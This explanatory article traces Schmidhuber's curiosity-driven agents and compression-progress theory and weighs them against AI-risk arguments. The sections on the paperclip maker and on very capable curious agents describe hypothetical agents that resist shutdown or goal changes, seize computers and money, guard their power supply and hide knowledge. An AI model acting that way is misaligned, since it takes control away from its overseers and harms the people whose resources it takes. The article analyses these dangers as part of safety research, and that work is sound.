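# Artificial curiosity and compression progress as built-in drives of AI agents

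## What it means to reward an agent for learning

Artificial curiosity is a way of designing an AI agent so that it earns reward for learning. Most learning agents earn reward for completing a task, such as winning a game, reaching a place or giving the right answer. A curious agent earns reward, sometimes its only reward, when its model of the world improves, for instance when it gets better at predicting what it will see next. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has built and described such agents since 1990, and he sees the same principle at work in science, art and humour. Some people have proposed this drive for general and even superhuman AI, an idea that early writers on the risks of AI attacked. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a powerful agent with an open-ended drive to learn would be more or less dangerous than one with a fixed task.

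### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent, meaning whatever makes the choices, learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent has to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

The blind cliff walk is a toy problem in which an agent walks along a narrow ledge of N squares. It observes which square it is on. One of its two actions moves it to the next square and the other sends it over the edge and back to the start, and it has to learn which is which separately for each square. The reward is zero everywhere except at the far end. Once the agent has reached the end, learning is easy, because the algorithm can make the actions that led there more likely. Until then, it has no reward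 to learn from. Salimans and Chen (2018) estimate in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that finding the first reward takes roughly 2^N random steps. That is about a thousand steps for ten squares, a million for twenty and a trillion for forty.

Real tasks can look like this too. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key. To reach it, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. According to Salimans and Chen, random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, the DeepMind agent that made reinforcement learning on Atari games famous in 2015, explored mostly by mixing in random moves. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN still had a score of 0 after 200 million frames.

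Language models have the same difficulty. A common way to train them on hard problems is to sample several answers, mark each one right or wrong, and shift the model towards the better ones. If every answer is wrong, none is better than the others, so the model does not change. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) defines a hard problem as one that a model fails in all 64 attempts, and reports little or no improvement from training on such problems directly.

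Curiosity is one answer to this, because an agent that earns reward for learning has something to aim for on the ledge long before it reaches the end. Some other answers work very well. Salimans and Chen recorded a single human playthrough of Montezuma's Revenge and started their agent one jump away from the key, then gradually moved the starting point back. On the cliff walk, the same method cuts the learning time from exponential in N to roughly N squared, and in the game the agent scored 74,500, a little more than the human demonstration. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tried several remedies on a graph-search task that their language model had never solved. Mixing easier examples into the training set worked, but denser rewards and incentives for diverse answers both failed. *POPE* (2026) likewise found that encouraging a small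 language model to vary its word choices left the share of unsolved problems about the same.

So a bonus for trying new things doesn't always work. But the methods that did work needed either a person who could already do the task or a supply of easier versions of it, so curiosity is most attractive when neither is available.

### Paying the agent for a better model

A curious agent needs a world model, which predicts what the agent will observe, given its past and its actions. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, lists three further parts: a learning algorithm that keeps improving the model, a measure of how much it has improved, and a separate reinforcement learner that picks actions to make that measure large. The total reward has two components. External reward comes from the environment or a teacher, such as a positive reward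 for reaching a goal or a negative one for bumping into a wall. Intrinsic reward, or curiosity reward, is a number the agent computes from changes in its own world model, and it is the only reward a purely curious agent receives.

Schmidhuber illustrates reward for learning with a room full of red and blue boxes. Every red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box generates pure noise. When the agent first opens a box of either color, its prediction error, the gap between forecast and observation, is high. Only the red boxes bring learning progress, a fall in that error over time. An agent rewarded for progress therefore settles on opening one red box after another, while an agent rewarded for error itself would have no reason to leave the blue ones.

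### Why prediction and compression are the same problem

Schmidhuber describes the world model sometimes as a predictor and sometimes as a compressor, a program that stores the agent's past observations in fewer bits. The two descriptions are interchangeable. Take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and suppose someone wants to record a long series of tosses. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails costs one bit per toss. Anyone who knows about the bias can do better by giving likely results short codes and unlikely results long ones. The best length for a result with predicted probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which comes to 0.15 bits for heads and 3.32 for tails. Nine tosses in ten are heads, so the average is

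$$0.9 \times 0.15 + 0.1 \times 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits per toss.}$$

Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, can use a fraction of a bit for a toss, even though a file holds only whole bits, because it codes the whole series at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictions, 90% for heads and 10% for tails. The first toss selects one of these pieces, the coder divides that piece in the same proportion for the second toss, and so on. The code is a binary number that identifies the last piece. Good predictions leave that piece fairly wide, so a short number is enough to identify it.

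What matters is how good the predictions are, as the same coin shows when the recorder holds different beliefs about it:

| Predicted chance of heads | Cost of heads (bits) | Cost of tails (bits) | Average cost per toss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.68 |

An agent that starts out assuming a fair coin and gradually learns the true odds moves from the first row of the table to the third. If it then re-encodes a history of 1,000 tosses, it saves about 530 bits. Such a saving is compression progress, which Schmidhuber later proposed as a general reward. After that, the agent can make no further progress on the coin, because no code can average fewer than 0.47 bits per toss, and overconfidence makes the code longer.

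The equivalence holds for much richer data than coin tosses. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out that the ordinary training objective of a language model is exactly this code length. They used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, to compress patches of photographs to 43.4% of their raw size. PNG, a format made for images, compressed them to 58.5%. But the model takes up space as well. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, but the result was about 14 times the size of the original once Delétang and colleagues counted the model's parameters. If an agent is rewarded for each bit it saves, the reward has to account for the model's size too, because otherwise the agent could "compress" its past by copying it into the model.

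The theoretical limit of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No general method can find that program, so every practical agent has to measure its progress with an imperfect compressor. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) describes Newton's law of gravity as a short piece of code that greatly shortens the record of falling apples, and Einstein's theory as allowing further compression by covering cases where Newton's predictions were off.

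### Ends, means and the paperclip maker

Any capable agent has some use for knowledge. A machine whose only purpose is making paperclips would study metallurgy, but its interest would be instrumental, meaning that it pursues the knowledge only as a means to something else. Decision theorists measure this kind of usefulness by the value of information, the expected improvement in one's decisions from learning something before acting. This value is zero for facts that will never change a decision, so the paperclip maker would stop studying metallurgy once learning more would not change its decisions. An agent with a terminal drive to learn, meaning that it pursues learning for its own sake, would continue as long as it could make progress.

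Schmidhuber justifies building curiosity into an agent on instrumental grounds. He grants that an ideal reinforcement learner would discover on its own that exploring is useful. But a real one has limited computing power and might take far too long to discover this where external reward is rare, so he would build the drive in from the start. He explicitly assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, setting aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. The agent therefore ends up pursuing curiosity for its own sake, although the designer wanted it as a means to other goals. Early writers on AI risk disagreed mainly about whether this is wise.

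Their standard of comparison was a powerful agent with a fixed external goal, one that concerns the state of the world and does not change as the agent learns. The AI researcher Omohundro used the example of a chess robot in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The robot cannot win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the example. The robot would also resist being made to play checkers, since it would then play less chess. It would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. It therefore has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against any of this.

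The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) generalizes this example in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine might have no final goal except making paperclips or calculating digits of pi. He adds that we shouldn't expect scientific curiosity to come automatically with intelligence. Yet almost any such goal gives the machine reasons to survive, keep its goal unchanged, think better and acquire resources. People can get in its way, and they are made of matter it could use. Even a modest goal may not prevent this conflict. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking its count forever, using more resources for each check, as long as no other action had a higher expected payoff.

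Several philosophers have since found this argument weaker than it looks. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help with most people's plans, but most people don't try to become one because trying would require too much sacrifice. Gallow models an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices become more likely than chance. The agent tends to favour choices that preserve its desires, leave less to luck and give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to pursue survival or resources.

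Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks how far an agent would go to gain power. Money is useful to him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would pursue power no matter how much it harmed humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments fail to show this. As part of his evidence, he asked the chatbot GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to give people tumours for research. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer about a hypothetical case is a poor guide to what a trained agent does, but his logical point doesn't depend on it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He thinks the claim about power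 contains some truth but often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals one cannot always tell which of its options gives it more power. The claim predicts more when absolute or nearly absolute power is within reach.

These objections mostly concern whether real AI systems will resemble the paperclip maker. They do little to weaken its use as a standard of comparison, because it is by definition very powerful and has no scruples that could compete with its one goal. For a fair comparison, the curious agent must be equally powerful and single-minded.

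Omohundro notes that a chess robot built to maximise the number in its own win counter could raise the number without playing chess. He thinks the remedy is to define the goal by what happens in the world. That remedy is harder to apply to curiosity reward, which measures a change inside the agent.

Four questions bring out how any particular design for curiosity compares with the paperclip maker:

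1. What would the drive's best possible outcome look like? For the paperclip maker it is a universe of paperclips. For a curious agent it depends on exactly what the reward measures, and small changes in the formula may lead to very different worlds.
2. Does the drive ever have enough? The biased coin runs dry at 0.47 bits per toss. An agent that has exhausted one coin can look for another, however, and the universe may contain a great many.
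3. Does it give reasons to survive and gather resources? Learning takes time, memory, computing power and instruments, which is close to Bostrom's list.
4. What place does it leave for people and their corrections? People might be worth studying, or they might be in the way. They might also want to switch the agent off or give it a different drive. The things that interest a curious agent change as it learns, but the rule that computes its reward stays the same, and Omohundro's argument about the chess robot and checkers could apply to that rule.

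## Schmidhuber's curious controllers, 1990 to 1997

Schmidhuber's first curious agent earned reward when its world model was wrong. The 1991 agent earned reward for improving its model, the 1995 agent for gaining information, and the 1997 agent for winning bets. Each change fixed a weakness in earlier designs and also changed what a very capable version of the agent would try to bring about.

### 1990: reward for prediction error

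The 1990 agent consisted of two recurrent neural networks, which have loops that let them remember earlier inputs. One was the world model, and the other, called the controller, chose the actions. Some of the agent's inputs came from "pain" units, which switched on when something bad happened, such as the agent hitting an obstacle. The controller used the model to find actions that would avoid pain.

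This arrangement can end in what Schmidhuber, in *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments*, calls deadlock. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that turning left leads to pain. The controller then always turns right, the model learns to predict right turns perfectly, and the agent never finds out that left was safe. Random actions can break the deadlock, but they are a crude remedy. Schmidhuber's more sophisticated one was to give the controller extra reward whenever the model's prediction failed to match reality. If $y_i(t)$ is the agent's $i$-th input at time $t$ and $\hat{y}_i(t)$ is the model's prediction of it, the prediction error is

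$$e(t) = \sum_i \left(y_i(t) - \hat{y}_i(t)\right)^2.$$

The model learned to reduce its prediction error, while the controller earned reward in proportion to that error. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), the model had an extra output that forecast its error, and the controller learned to choose actions that made this forecast high. The controller therefore sought out situations that the model could not yet predict. As the model learned from them, the error and the reward fell, so the controller turned to other situations.

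The same contest between two networks later became a standard way of generating images. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network makes pictures and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) argues that a GAN is his 1990 design in a very simple world. The controller produces a picture, the world returns 1 if the picture belongs to a given collection and 0 if it doesn't, and the model predicts which it will be. The controller is rewarded for the model's errors, so it learns to make realistic pictures. Error is a good reward here because the world's output is never random.

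There is little experimental evidence that the 1990 design works as a form of curiosity. The experiments in Schmidhuber's early paper tested the two networks with pain as the only reward. In one experiment, the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. It did best when the experimenters supplied a perfect model in advance, which left it nothing to be curious about. With that model, it improved from about 25 steps before failure to more than 1,000 in some trials.

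### The argument from noise

An agent rewarded for prediction error has no reason to leave a source of noise. A numerical example has three rooms, each with a lamp that shows red or green whenever the agent visits.

- In the predictable room the lamp is always red, and the model already knows this.
- In the random room each colour is equally likely on every visit.
- In the learnable room the lamp is always green, but the model has to find this out. It gives green a 50% chance on the first visit, 55% on the second and so on, up to 95% on the tenth.

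For simplicity, let the error be the probability that the model gave to the colour that did not appear. In the random room the best possible forecast is 50%, so the error is always 0.5. In the learnable room the error starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.05 per visit. The table compares the 1990 rule with its 1991 replacement, which rewards the fall in error.

| Room | Error on first visit | Error after tenth visit | Total reward for error (1990) | Total reward for improvement (1991) |
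|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Learnable | 0.50 | 0 | 2.75 | 0.50 |

Under the 1990 rule, the random room yields the most reward, and ten more visits to each room would add another 5 points there and none in the learnable room. This is the noisy-TV problem, which researchers reproduced in 2018 with a television in a simulated maze.

Schmidhuber notes that a regular pattern can cause the same problem as true randomness, because a pattern too complicated for the model is effectively noise to it. According to Stojanov and Kulakov (2006), in *On Curiosity in Intelligent Robotic Systems*, Schmidhuber's first curiosity paper suggested that a more realistic rule would reward small errors and discourage large ones. Under that rule, the agent would avoid a wildly flickering screen but would still be drawn to a faint hiss that makes every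 prediction slightly wrong.

Schmidhuber described the mistake himself in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), writing that the 1990 design "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a predictor with a high error would improve.

### 1991: reward for improvement

Rewarding improvement sounds simple, but an agent can't read its improvement off a single observation. A lucky guess in the random room looks like progress and an unlucky one looks like a setback. The 1991 agent therefore had a separate confidence module, which learned how large the model's error usually was in each situation. After every step the agent updated this module and received the difference between the old and new estimates:

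$$r(t) = r_{\text{ext}}(t) + \left(\text{expected error before} - \text{expected error after}\right),$$

where $r_{\text{ext}}$ is any external reward. If the expected error in the random room happens to drift from 0.50 up to 0.52, the agent loses 0.02, and it gets the 0.02 back when the estimate returns. Over time the gains and losses cancel.

Schmidhuber also proposed replacing the confidence module with a network called H, which forecasts how the model's predictions will change as it learns. The reward is the size of the forecast change, whether up or down. In the learnable room, every visit raises the model's prediction for green by 0.05, so H learns to forecast that change. In the random room, a green lamp raises the prediction and a red one lowers it, so H learns to forecast a change of about zero. H has to average the changes before the agent ignores their direction, because averaging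 their sizes instead would make the random room earn reward forever.

Cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a small modern re-creation, shows how easily noise can become rewarding again. Its agent chooses among a fixed, a random and a learnable region, and is rewarded when the average error in a region falls. A rise counts as zero instead of a loss, so chance falls in the random region earn a little reward that chance rises never cancel. In a typical run of 5,000 steps, the agent spent 43% of its time in the learnable region, 33% in the random one and 24% in the fixed one. The regions ranked in that order in all ten runs.

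In the original experiment, the agent moved around a two-dimensional world with 100 states, which reacted to its actions randomly in some places and by fixed rules in others. Schmidhuber compared the curious agent with one that moved at random, and scored both by how well their models predicted the reactions that followed fixed rules. The curious agent's error fell up to ten times faster, because it soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. This supports the argument from noise, since part of the world was unpredictable. But random movement is a weak baseline, and the experiment measured only the quality of the model, not whether a better model helped the agent with any other task.

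The 1991 rule also has a loophole, which matters more as agents become more capable. The agent measures improvement only for its current situation, but a neural network can overwrite something old when it learns something new, a danger Schmidhuber had already noted in his early paper. The model could forget the learnable room while the agent is elsewhere, without the agent losing any reward, and the agent could then return and earn the same 0.50 again.

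Penalizing the agent for forgetting would stop it from gaining extra reward by forgetting and relearning. If the errors after successive visits are $e_0, e_1, \dots, e_n$, the rewards $e_0 - e_1$, $e_1 - e_2$ and so on add up to $e_0 - e_n$. This total can't exceed the initial error, however often the agent forgets and relearns. But catching every instance of forgetting requires testing the model on everything the agent has seen, which Schmidhuber proposed only in his later compression framework. He concedes in his 2006 review that all the earlier implementations ignored the misleading effects of a model that keeps changing.

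### 1995: reward for information gain

A random lamp still has something to teach, namely its odds. The lamp might be green half the time or 90% of the time, and an agent that knows which can make better bets even though it can't predict any single visit. Information gain measures this kind of learning. If an observation changes the agent's probabilities from $p_k$ to $q_k$, the gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two:

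$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{p_k} \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent thinks both equally likely. It tosses the coin and sees heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is biased rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.643,$$

and the information gain is

$$0.643 \log_2 \frac{0.643}{0.5} + 0.357 \log_2 \frac{0.357}{0.5} \approx 0.06 \text{ bits.}$$

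Tails would have lowered the probability of bias to 0.167, for a gain of 0.35 bits. Tails is much better evidence than heads because the biased coin rarely produces it. Once the agent is almost sure which coin it has, further tosses give it almost no information, even if the coin is fair and every toss remains unpredictable. Similarly, the noisy television provides almost no information once the agent knows the odds of what will appear on it.

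Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, built an agent on this idea. Its model was a table of how often each next state had followed each state and action, and it used the proportions as its probabilities. The reward was the change in these probabilities, for which the paper proposes three measures: the total change, the change in entropy (a measure of how uncertain the next state is), and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities. The paper's tables of results cover only the first two, although Schmidhuber's later summaries describe the reward as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

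With the counting model, the agent receives no reward for learning a fixed fact. After one visit to the learnable room, the table already predicts that the lamp is always green, and the first visit earns nothing by definition. If the lamp in the random room alternates between red and green, ten visits there earn about 2.6 units under the total-change measure. The 1995 agent therefore prefers the random room too, but its reward there shrinks as its estimates settle.

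The experiments used worlds of this kind. The small world had ten states in a row, with ten actions in each. In the first nine states, nine actions did nothing and the tenth moved the agent to the next state. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state, so almost everything worth learning was there. The table shows how far the models still were from the true probabilities, so lower numbers are better.

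| Steps | Random search | Reward for entropy change | Reward for probability change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204.93 | 204.93 | 204.93 |
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 | 65.49 |
| 8,192 | 3.72 | 4.08 | 3.88 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 | 2.30 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The curious agents did much worse than random search at first, probably because they got no reward for fixed facts and so left many simple actions untried. They took more than 8,000 steps to overtake random search, in a world with only 100 combinations of state and action. After that they were clearly better.

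A larger version of the world had 100 states and 100 actions. Storck and colleagues measured how long each agent took to discover nearly all of its randomness. Random search needed 1.6 billion steps, while the curious agent needed 26 million, about 60 times fewer.

The layout of the world largely explains the size of this gain. A random walker in the larger world needs about 100 tries to move one state along, so after each visit to the last state it takes about 5,000 steps to get back. An agent that heads straight there takes about 50. Any agent with a reason to go to the last state could therefore collect up to 100 times as much useful data as a random walker. The 1990 agent would have had such a reason, since the last state is the only place where predictions keep failing. The experiment therefore shows that curiosity works better than random exploration, but not that information gain is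 a better reward than prediction error. Testing that would require a world with a noise source whose odds the agent already knew, as well as something else to learn.

Storck and colleagues mention further experiments in which curiosity helped the agent collect external reward in one world and slowed it down in another. Schmidhuber wrote in his 2006 review that all his early systems showed that curiosity can help an agent collect external reward faster, but in his 2010 overview he credited only the designs from 1991 onwards with showing this. The effect depends on whether seeking out things to learn also leads the agent towards external reward.

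Worlds this small are good for checking that a reward leads an agent to the right place, because the experimenter knows in advance where that place is. They don't show what an agent would do if there were always more for it to learn. These agents also could not build anything, alter their own sensors or stop anyone from switching them off, so the experiments could not have revealed a dangerous strategy even if the reward favoured one.

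### 1997: two programs that bet against each other

The earlier agents learned to predict their next input or state, whether or not it was interesting. The 1997 design lets the agent invent its own questions. In the random room, for example, no one can predict the next colour, but it is almost certain that at least 30 of the next 100 visits will show green. An agent that can ask about all 100 visits together can find regularities that a step-by-step predictor cannot express.

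Schmidhuber's agent has two "brains", left and right, each a set of adjustable probabilities for choosing a program's instructions. The brains jointly assemble an experiment, which is a program that acts on the world or on the agent's memory and then computes a yes-or-no answer from what happens. Each brain can predict the answer. If their predictions differ and both accept the bet, the agent runs the experiment, and a stake such as 1.0 moves from the loser to the winner. The programs can include instructions that change the brains' probabilities, so the agent can also modify how it learns.

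One brain's gain is the other's loss, so a brain earns reward from a question only while it has learned something the other hasn't. In the predictable room, both brains predict red, so they have nothing to bet on. In the random room, neither can do better than chance, so wins and losses even out. Suppose the lamp in the learnable room is always green, and the left brain has learned this by the third visit while the right brain keeps predicting red through the fifth. At one unit per bet, the left brain gains 3 units and the right brain loses 3. These losses give the right brain an incentive to learn the rule, and once it has, neither brain can earn further reward from the room.

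Each computational step can also carry a small penalty, which favours simple experiments that still surprise one of the brains. This addresses a weakness in the earlier rewards, which did not depend on how much computation a discovery required. Schmidhuber reports that this system also collected external reward faster with curiosity than without it.

### The same agents with far more ability

A very capable version of the 1990 agent would try to keep its world model badly wrong for as long as the agent exists, because its reward is the model's squared error. A screen that flips at random between black and white would therefore earn it more reward than grey static. It could also prevent the model from learning, so that the errors persist. Neither strategy takes many resources, so the agent would seek fewer than a paperclip maker would. But it would still have a reason to protect the screen,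 its power supply and itself. Like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, it could go on spending resources to make sure that all three are safe, without giving people any knowledge in return.

If the forgetting loophole stayed open, the 1991 agent could also settle into a routine that needs few resources, learning and forgetting the same few facts forever. If the designer closed the loophole, the agent would need a constant supply of new patterns within its reach, and these would get harder to find as the easy ones ran out. Closing the loophole would therefore make the agent a better scientist but also give it more reason to acquire resources.

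For the 1995 agent, the choice between the three measures of change matters. After $c$ tosses of a fair coin, one more toss changes the estimated probabilities by a total of about $1/c$. The sum of these changes grows slowly but without limit. It increases by about 7 between a thousand tosses and a million, and by another 7 between a million and a billion. The Kullback-Leibler divergence shrinks much faster, roughly as $1/c^2$, and all the tosses after the thousandth together add less than a thousandth of a bit. Storck and colleagues give the rate as $1/c$ for all three measures and expect the choice to make no essential difference, which may be true over the length of their experiments. Over a very long life, though, an agent rewarded for the total change in probabilities could keep collecting reward from a single coin long after an agent rewarded for the divergence had almost stopped receiving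 any.

A capable agent with the divergence reward would get more reward by continually finding or making new coins with unknown odds and tossing each one a few times. The same holds for any process whose odds it doesn't know, including the effects of its actions on people. The formula includes what the agent learns from an experiment but not any harm the experiment does.

The betting agent is harder to predict because its two brains have opposing goals. Each brain gains from the other's ignorance, so it has a reason to withhold what it knows. It could toss a coin, remember the result and offer a bet on it. The other brain can protect itself by refusing. If both became very good at this game, they might stop betting altogether, since an offer to bet is a sign that the other brain knows something. Any penalty for computation would then make experiments reduce the agent's total reward, and without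 external reward it would have no reason left to explore.

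## Compression progress as a general drive, 2006 to 2010

The agents of the 1990s earned reward for learning to predict fairly narrow things, such as the next input or the outcome of a bet. Between 2006 and 2010, Schmidhuber generalized the idea so that an agent earns reward whenever it finds a shorter way to store everything it has ever observed. He wanted designers to build this drive into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn almost any task, and expected some of the resulting machines to become scientists, artists or comedians.

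### Saving bits, step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Store the whole history of observations, actions and rewards.
2. Keep improving a compressor that encodes this history.
3. Give the agent curiosity reward for every bit the improved compressor saves.
4. Let a reinforcement learner choose the actions that should bring in the most reward over the rest of the agent's life.

The agent stores everything because its history is its only evidence about the world, and readings that look random now may later turn out to follow a rule. Schmidhuber estimates that even a human brain has enough room to do this. If half of its 100 trillion synapses held six bits each, it could record 100,000 bits for every second of a long life, about the data rate of a film.

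The reward for an improvement between time $t$ and time $t+1$ is

$$r(t+1) = C(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)) - C(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)).$$

Here $h(\le t+1)$ is the history up to and including time $t+1$, $p(t)$ is the old compressor and $p(t+1)$ is the new one. $C(p, h)$ is the number of bits needed to store a history $h$ with a compressor $p$, including the bits that describe $p$ itself. The reward is therefore the history's size under the old compressor minus its size under the new one.

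In *Artificial Curiosity for Autonomous Space Exploration*, Graziano, Glasmachers and colleagues use the example of a planetary rover that records the temperature once a minute. Suppose each reading takes 12 bits and a day has 1,440 minutes. After ten days the rover's compressor detects that the temperature follows nearly the same curve every day. It can now store the curve once and use only 4 bits per reading to record the small deviation from it.

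| | Old compressor (bits) | New compressor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Daily curve | 0 | 17,280 |
| Ten days of readings | 172,800 | 57,600 |
| Total | 172,800 | 74,880 |

The rover receives a reward of 97,920. If it had used the curve after only one day, the curve and the deviations together would have taken 23,040 bits, compared with 17,280 for the plain readings, so the curve would not yet have saved any bits.

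Both compressors have to work on the same history, because otherwise the reward would reflect the arrival of new data as well as learning. Suppose the rover has nothing more to learn and records an eleventh day, which adds 5,760 bits to its history. If the formula compared the old compressor on ten days with the new one on eleven, the rover would lose 5,760 units of reward, and its best plan would be to cover the sensor so that the readings never changed. When both compressors are run on all eleven days, the reward is correctly zero. Testing on the whole history also closes the forgetting loophole of the 1991 agent.

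This testing takes a lot of computation. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the agent keeps acting while a separate process copies the history, measures how well the current compressor compresses it, looks for a better compressor and measures again. The process may take many time steps, and some of it could happen while the agent "sleeps". The reward for a discovery can therefore arrive long after the actions that led to it, which makes it hard for the reinforcement learner to identify those actions. Each test also takes longer as the history grows, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that his working systems had used only parts of the history.

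Graziano and colleagues suggest a substitute that needs less computation and uses a fixed compressor such as gzip, a common file-compression program. It measures how many bits gzip saves by compressing two parts of the history together instead of separately, and rewards observations that increase this saving. In their illustration, observations that shared 80% of their content soon stopped adding much, those that shared about 10% became rewarding only after around 20 had accumulated, and random ones were never rewarded. But a fixed compressor doesn't learn, so this reward measures only how well new data fit the old.

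### Dark rooms and white noise

An agent gets no curiosity reward when learning can't compress its history any further, whether the compressed history is tiny or enormous. In a dark room, the agent sees the same black image at every step. Once it has learned this, it can store any further darkness in almost no bits, and more learning doesn't reduce that number. The reward is also zero in front of a screen with 1,000 pixels that each turn black or white at random, because every image takes 1,000 bits and no compressor can reduce that on average.

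The dark room is a harder problem for some other theories of behaviour. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues proposed agents that act to make their observations match their predictions. They recognised the obvious objection that such an agent should shut itself in a dark room and cover its ears. Schmidhuber replies that his agent would get bored there and leave to look for new patterns.

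Whether data count as noise depends on the compressor. The digits of π look random if one only counts how often each sequence of digits appears, yet a short program can compute them all. An agent with a purely statistical compressor would get no more reward from π than from the flickering screen, while one that could discover the program would get a large reward. Encrypted data also look random despite their underlying order, and critics later used them as an argument against the whole proposal.

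### Beauty, interest and boredom

Schmidhuber uses the same quantities to define beauty. For an observer $O$ at time $t$, the beauty $B$ of some data $D$ is minus the number of bits that the observer needs to encode them, so a shorter description means more beauty. Interestingness $I$ is the rate at which beauty changes:

$$I(D, O(t)) = \frac{\partial B(D, O(t))}{\partial t}.$$

In this example, a listener hears the same melody five times and gradually picks up its structure. The numbers are invented to show how the two quantities diverge.

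| Hearing | Bits needed to store the melody | Bits saved since the last hearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | – |
| 2 | 350 | 150 |
| 3 | 230 | 120 |
| 4 | 200 | 30 |
| 5 | 200 | 0 |

By the fifth hearing, the melody is as beautiful to this listener as it will ever be, but it is no longer interesting. A random string of notes would have stayed at 500 bits throughout, and the listener would have found it neither beautiful nor interesting.

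Under these definitions, both beauty and interest depend on the observer. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, Schmidhuber (2007) suggests that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because most people find its structure harder to hear, and notes that listeners who have studied it tend to like it more. Earlier writers on aesthetics, such as the philosopher Max Bense, had looked for an ideal mixture of order and surprise in the work itself. A fixed mixture cannot explain why the melody in the table becomes boring, since its notes stay the same.

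### Does the drive ever have enough?

A fixed body of data can yield only a limited amount of reward. The rover's ten-day record took 172,800 bits to begin with, so no series of discoveries about those ten days could save more than that. In general, if an agent improves its compressor from $p_0$ to $p_n$ while its history $h$ stays the same, the intermediate sizes cancel and the rewards add up to

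$$C(p_0, h) - C(p_n, h) \le C(p_0, h) - K(h),$$

where $K(h)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the history, the theoretical limit of compression. The agent can reach this total in one leap or in a thousand small steps, but it can't go beyond it.

To keep earning reward, the agent needs new kinds of data. Graziano and colleagues describe a rover that finds an unfamiliar temperature pattern inside a crater and earns reward while it learns the pattern. It earns very little from a second crater of the same size and shape. Craters of other shapes are worth exploring until the rover can predict the temperature in any crater, and then it has to find something else to learn. An agent rewarded for making paperclips could repeat one action forever, because the millionth paperclip counts as much as the first. A curious agent eventually stops earning reward from any particular thing, but its drive continues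 as long as there is something left to learn.

Schmidhuber points out that an agent can also generate new data itself if it records its own calculations. It can invent number sequences that follow unknown laws, as some mathematicians do without caring about the external world. Such an agent might leave most of the planet alone. It would still need computers for its mathematics, and its storage would have to keep growing because the first step of the method is to keep all data.

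How long the reward lasts also depends on how the formula treats computing time. Schmidhuber considers it possible that a program could compute the entire history of the universe. If an agent found a short program of this kind and only length counted, the agent would have little left to gain, because it could store any observation as a place and time in the program's output. Schmidhuber's alternative measure adds the logarithm of the running time, so that halving the time counts the same as saving one bit. This changes little, since a shortcut that cuts a trillion steps to a million saves only about 20 bits. But he also considers compressors that must keep up with incoming data using a fixed amount of computation per second. Simulating the universe would be too slow for them, so the agent would still be rewarded for discovering chemistry, biology and psychology as quick approximations.

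### Science, art and jokes

In Schmidhuber's view, scientists and artists do much the same thing, which is to produce data with regularities that nobody had noticed. He calls a very large improvement in compression a "discovery". Scientists state the regularity exactly, as in a law of physics, while someone looking at a painting may feel the progress without being able to say which memories have become easier to compress. He also applies the idea to his own experience of learning to juggle, during which he noticed in the mirror that he grinned every time he made progress.

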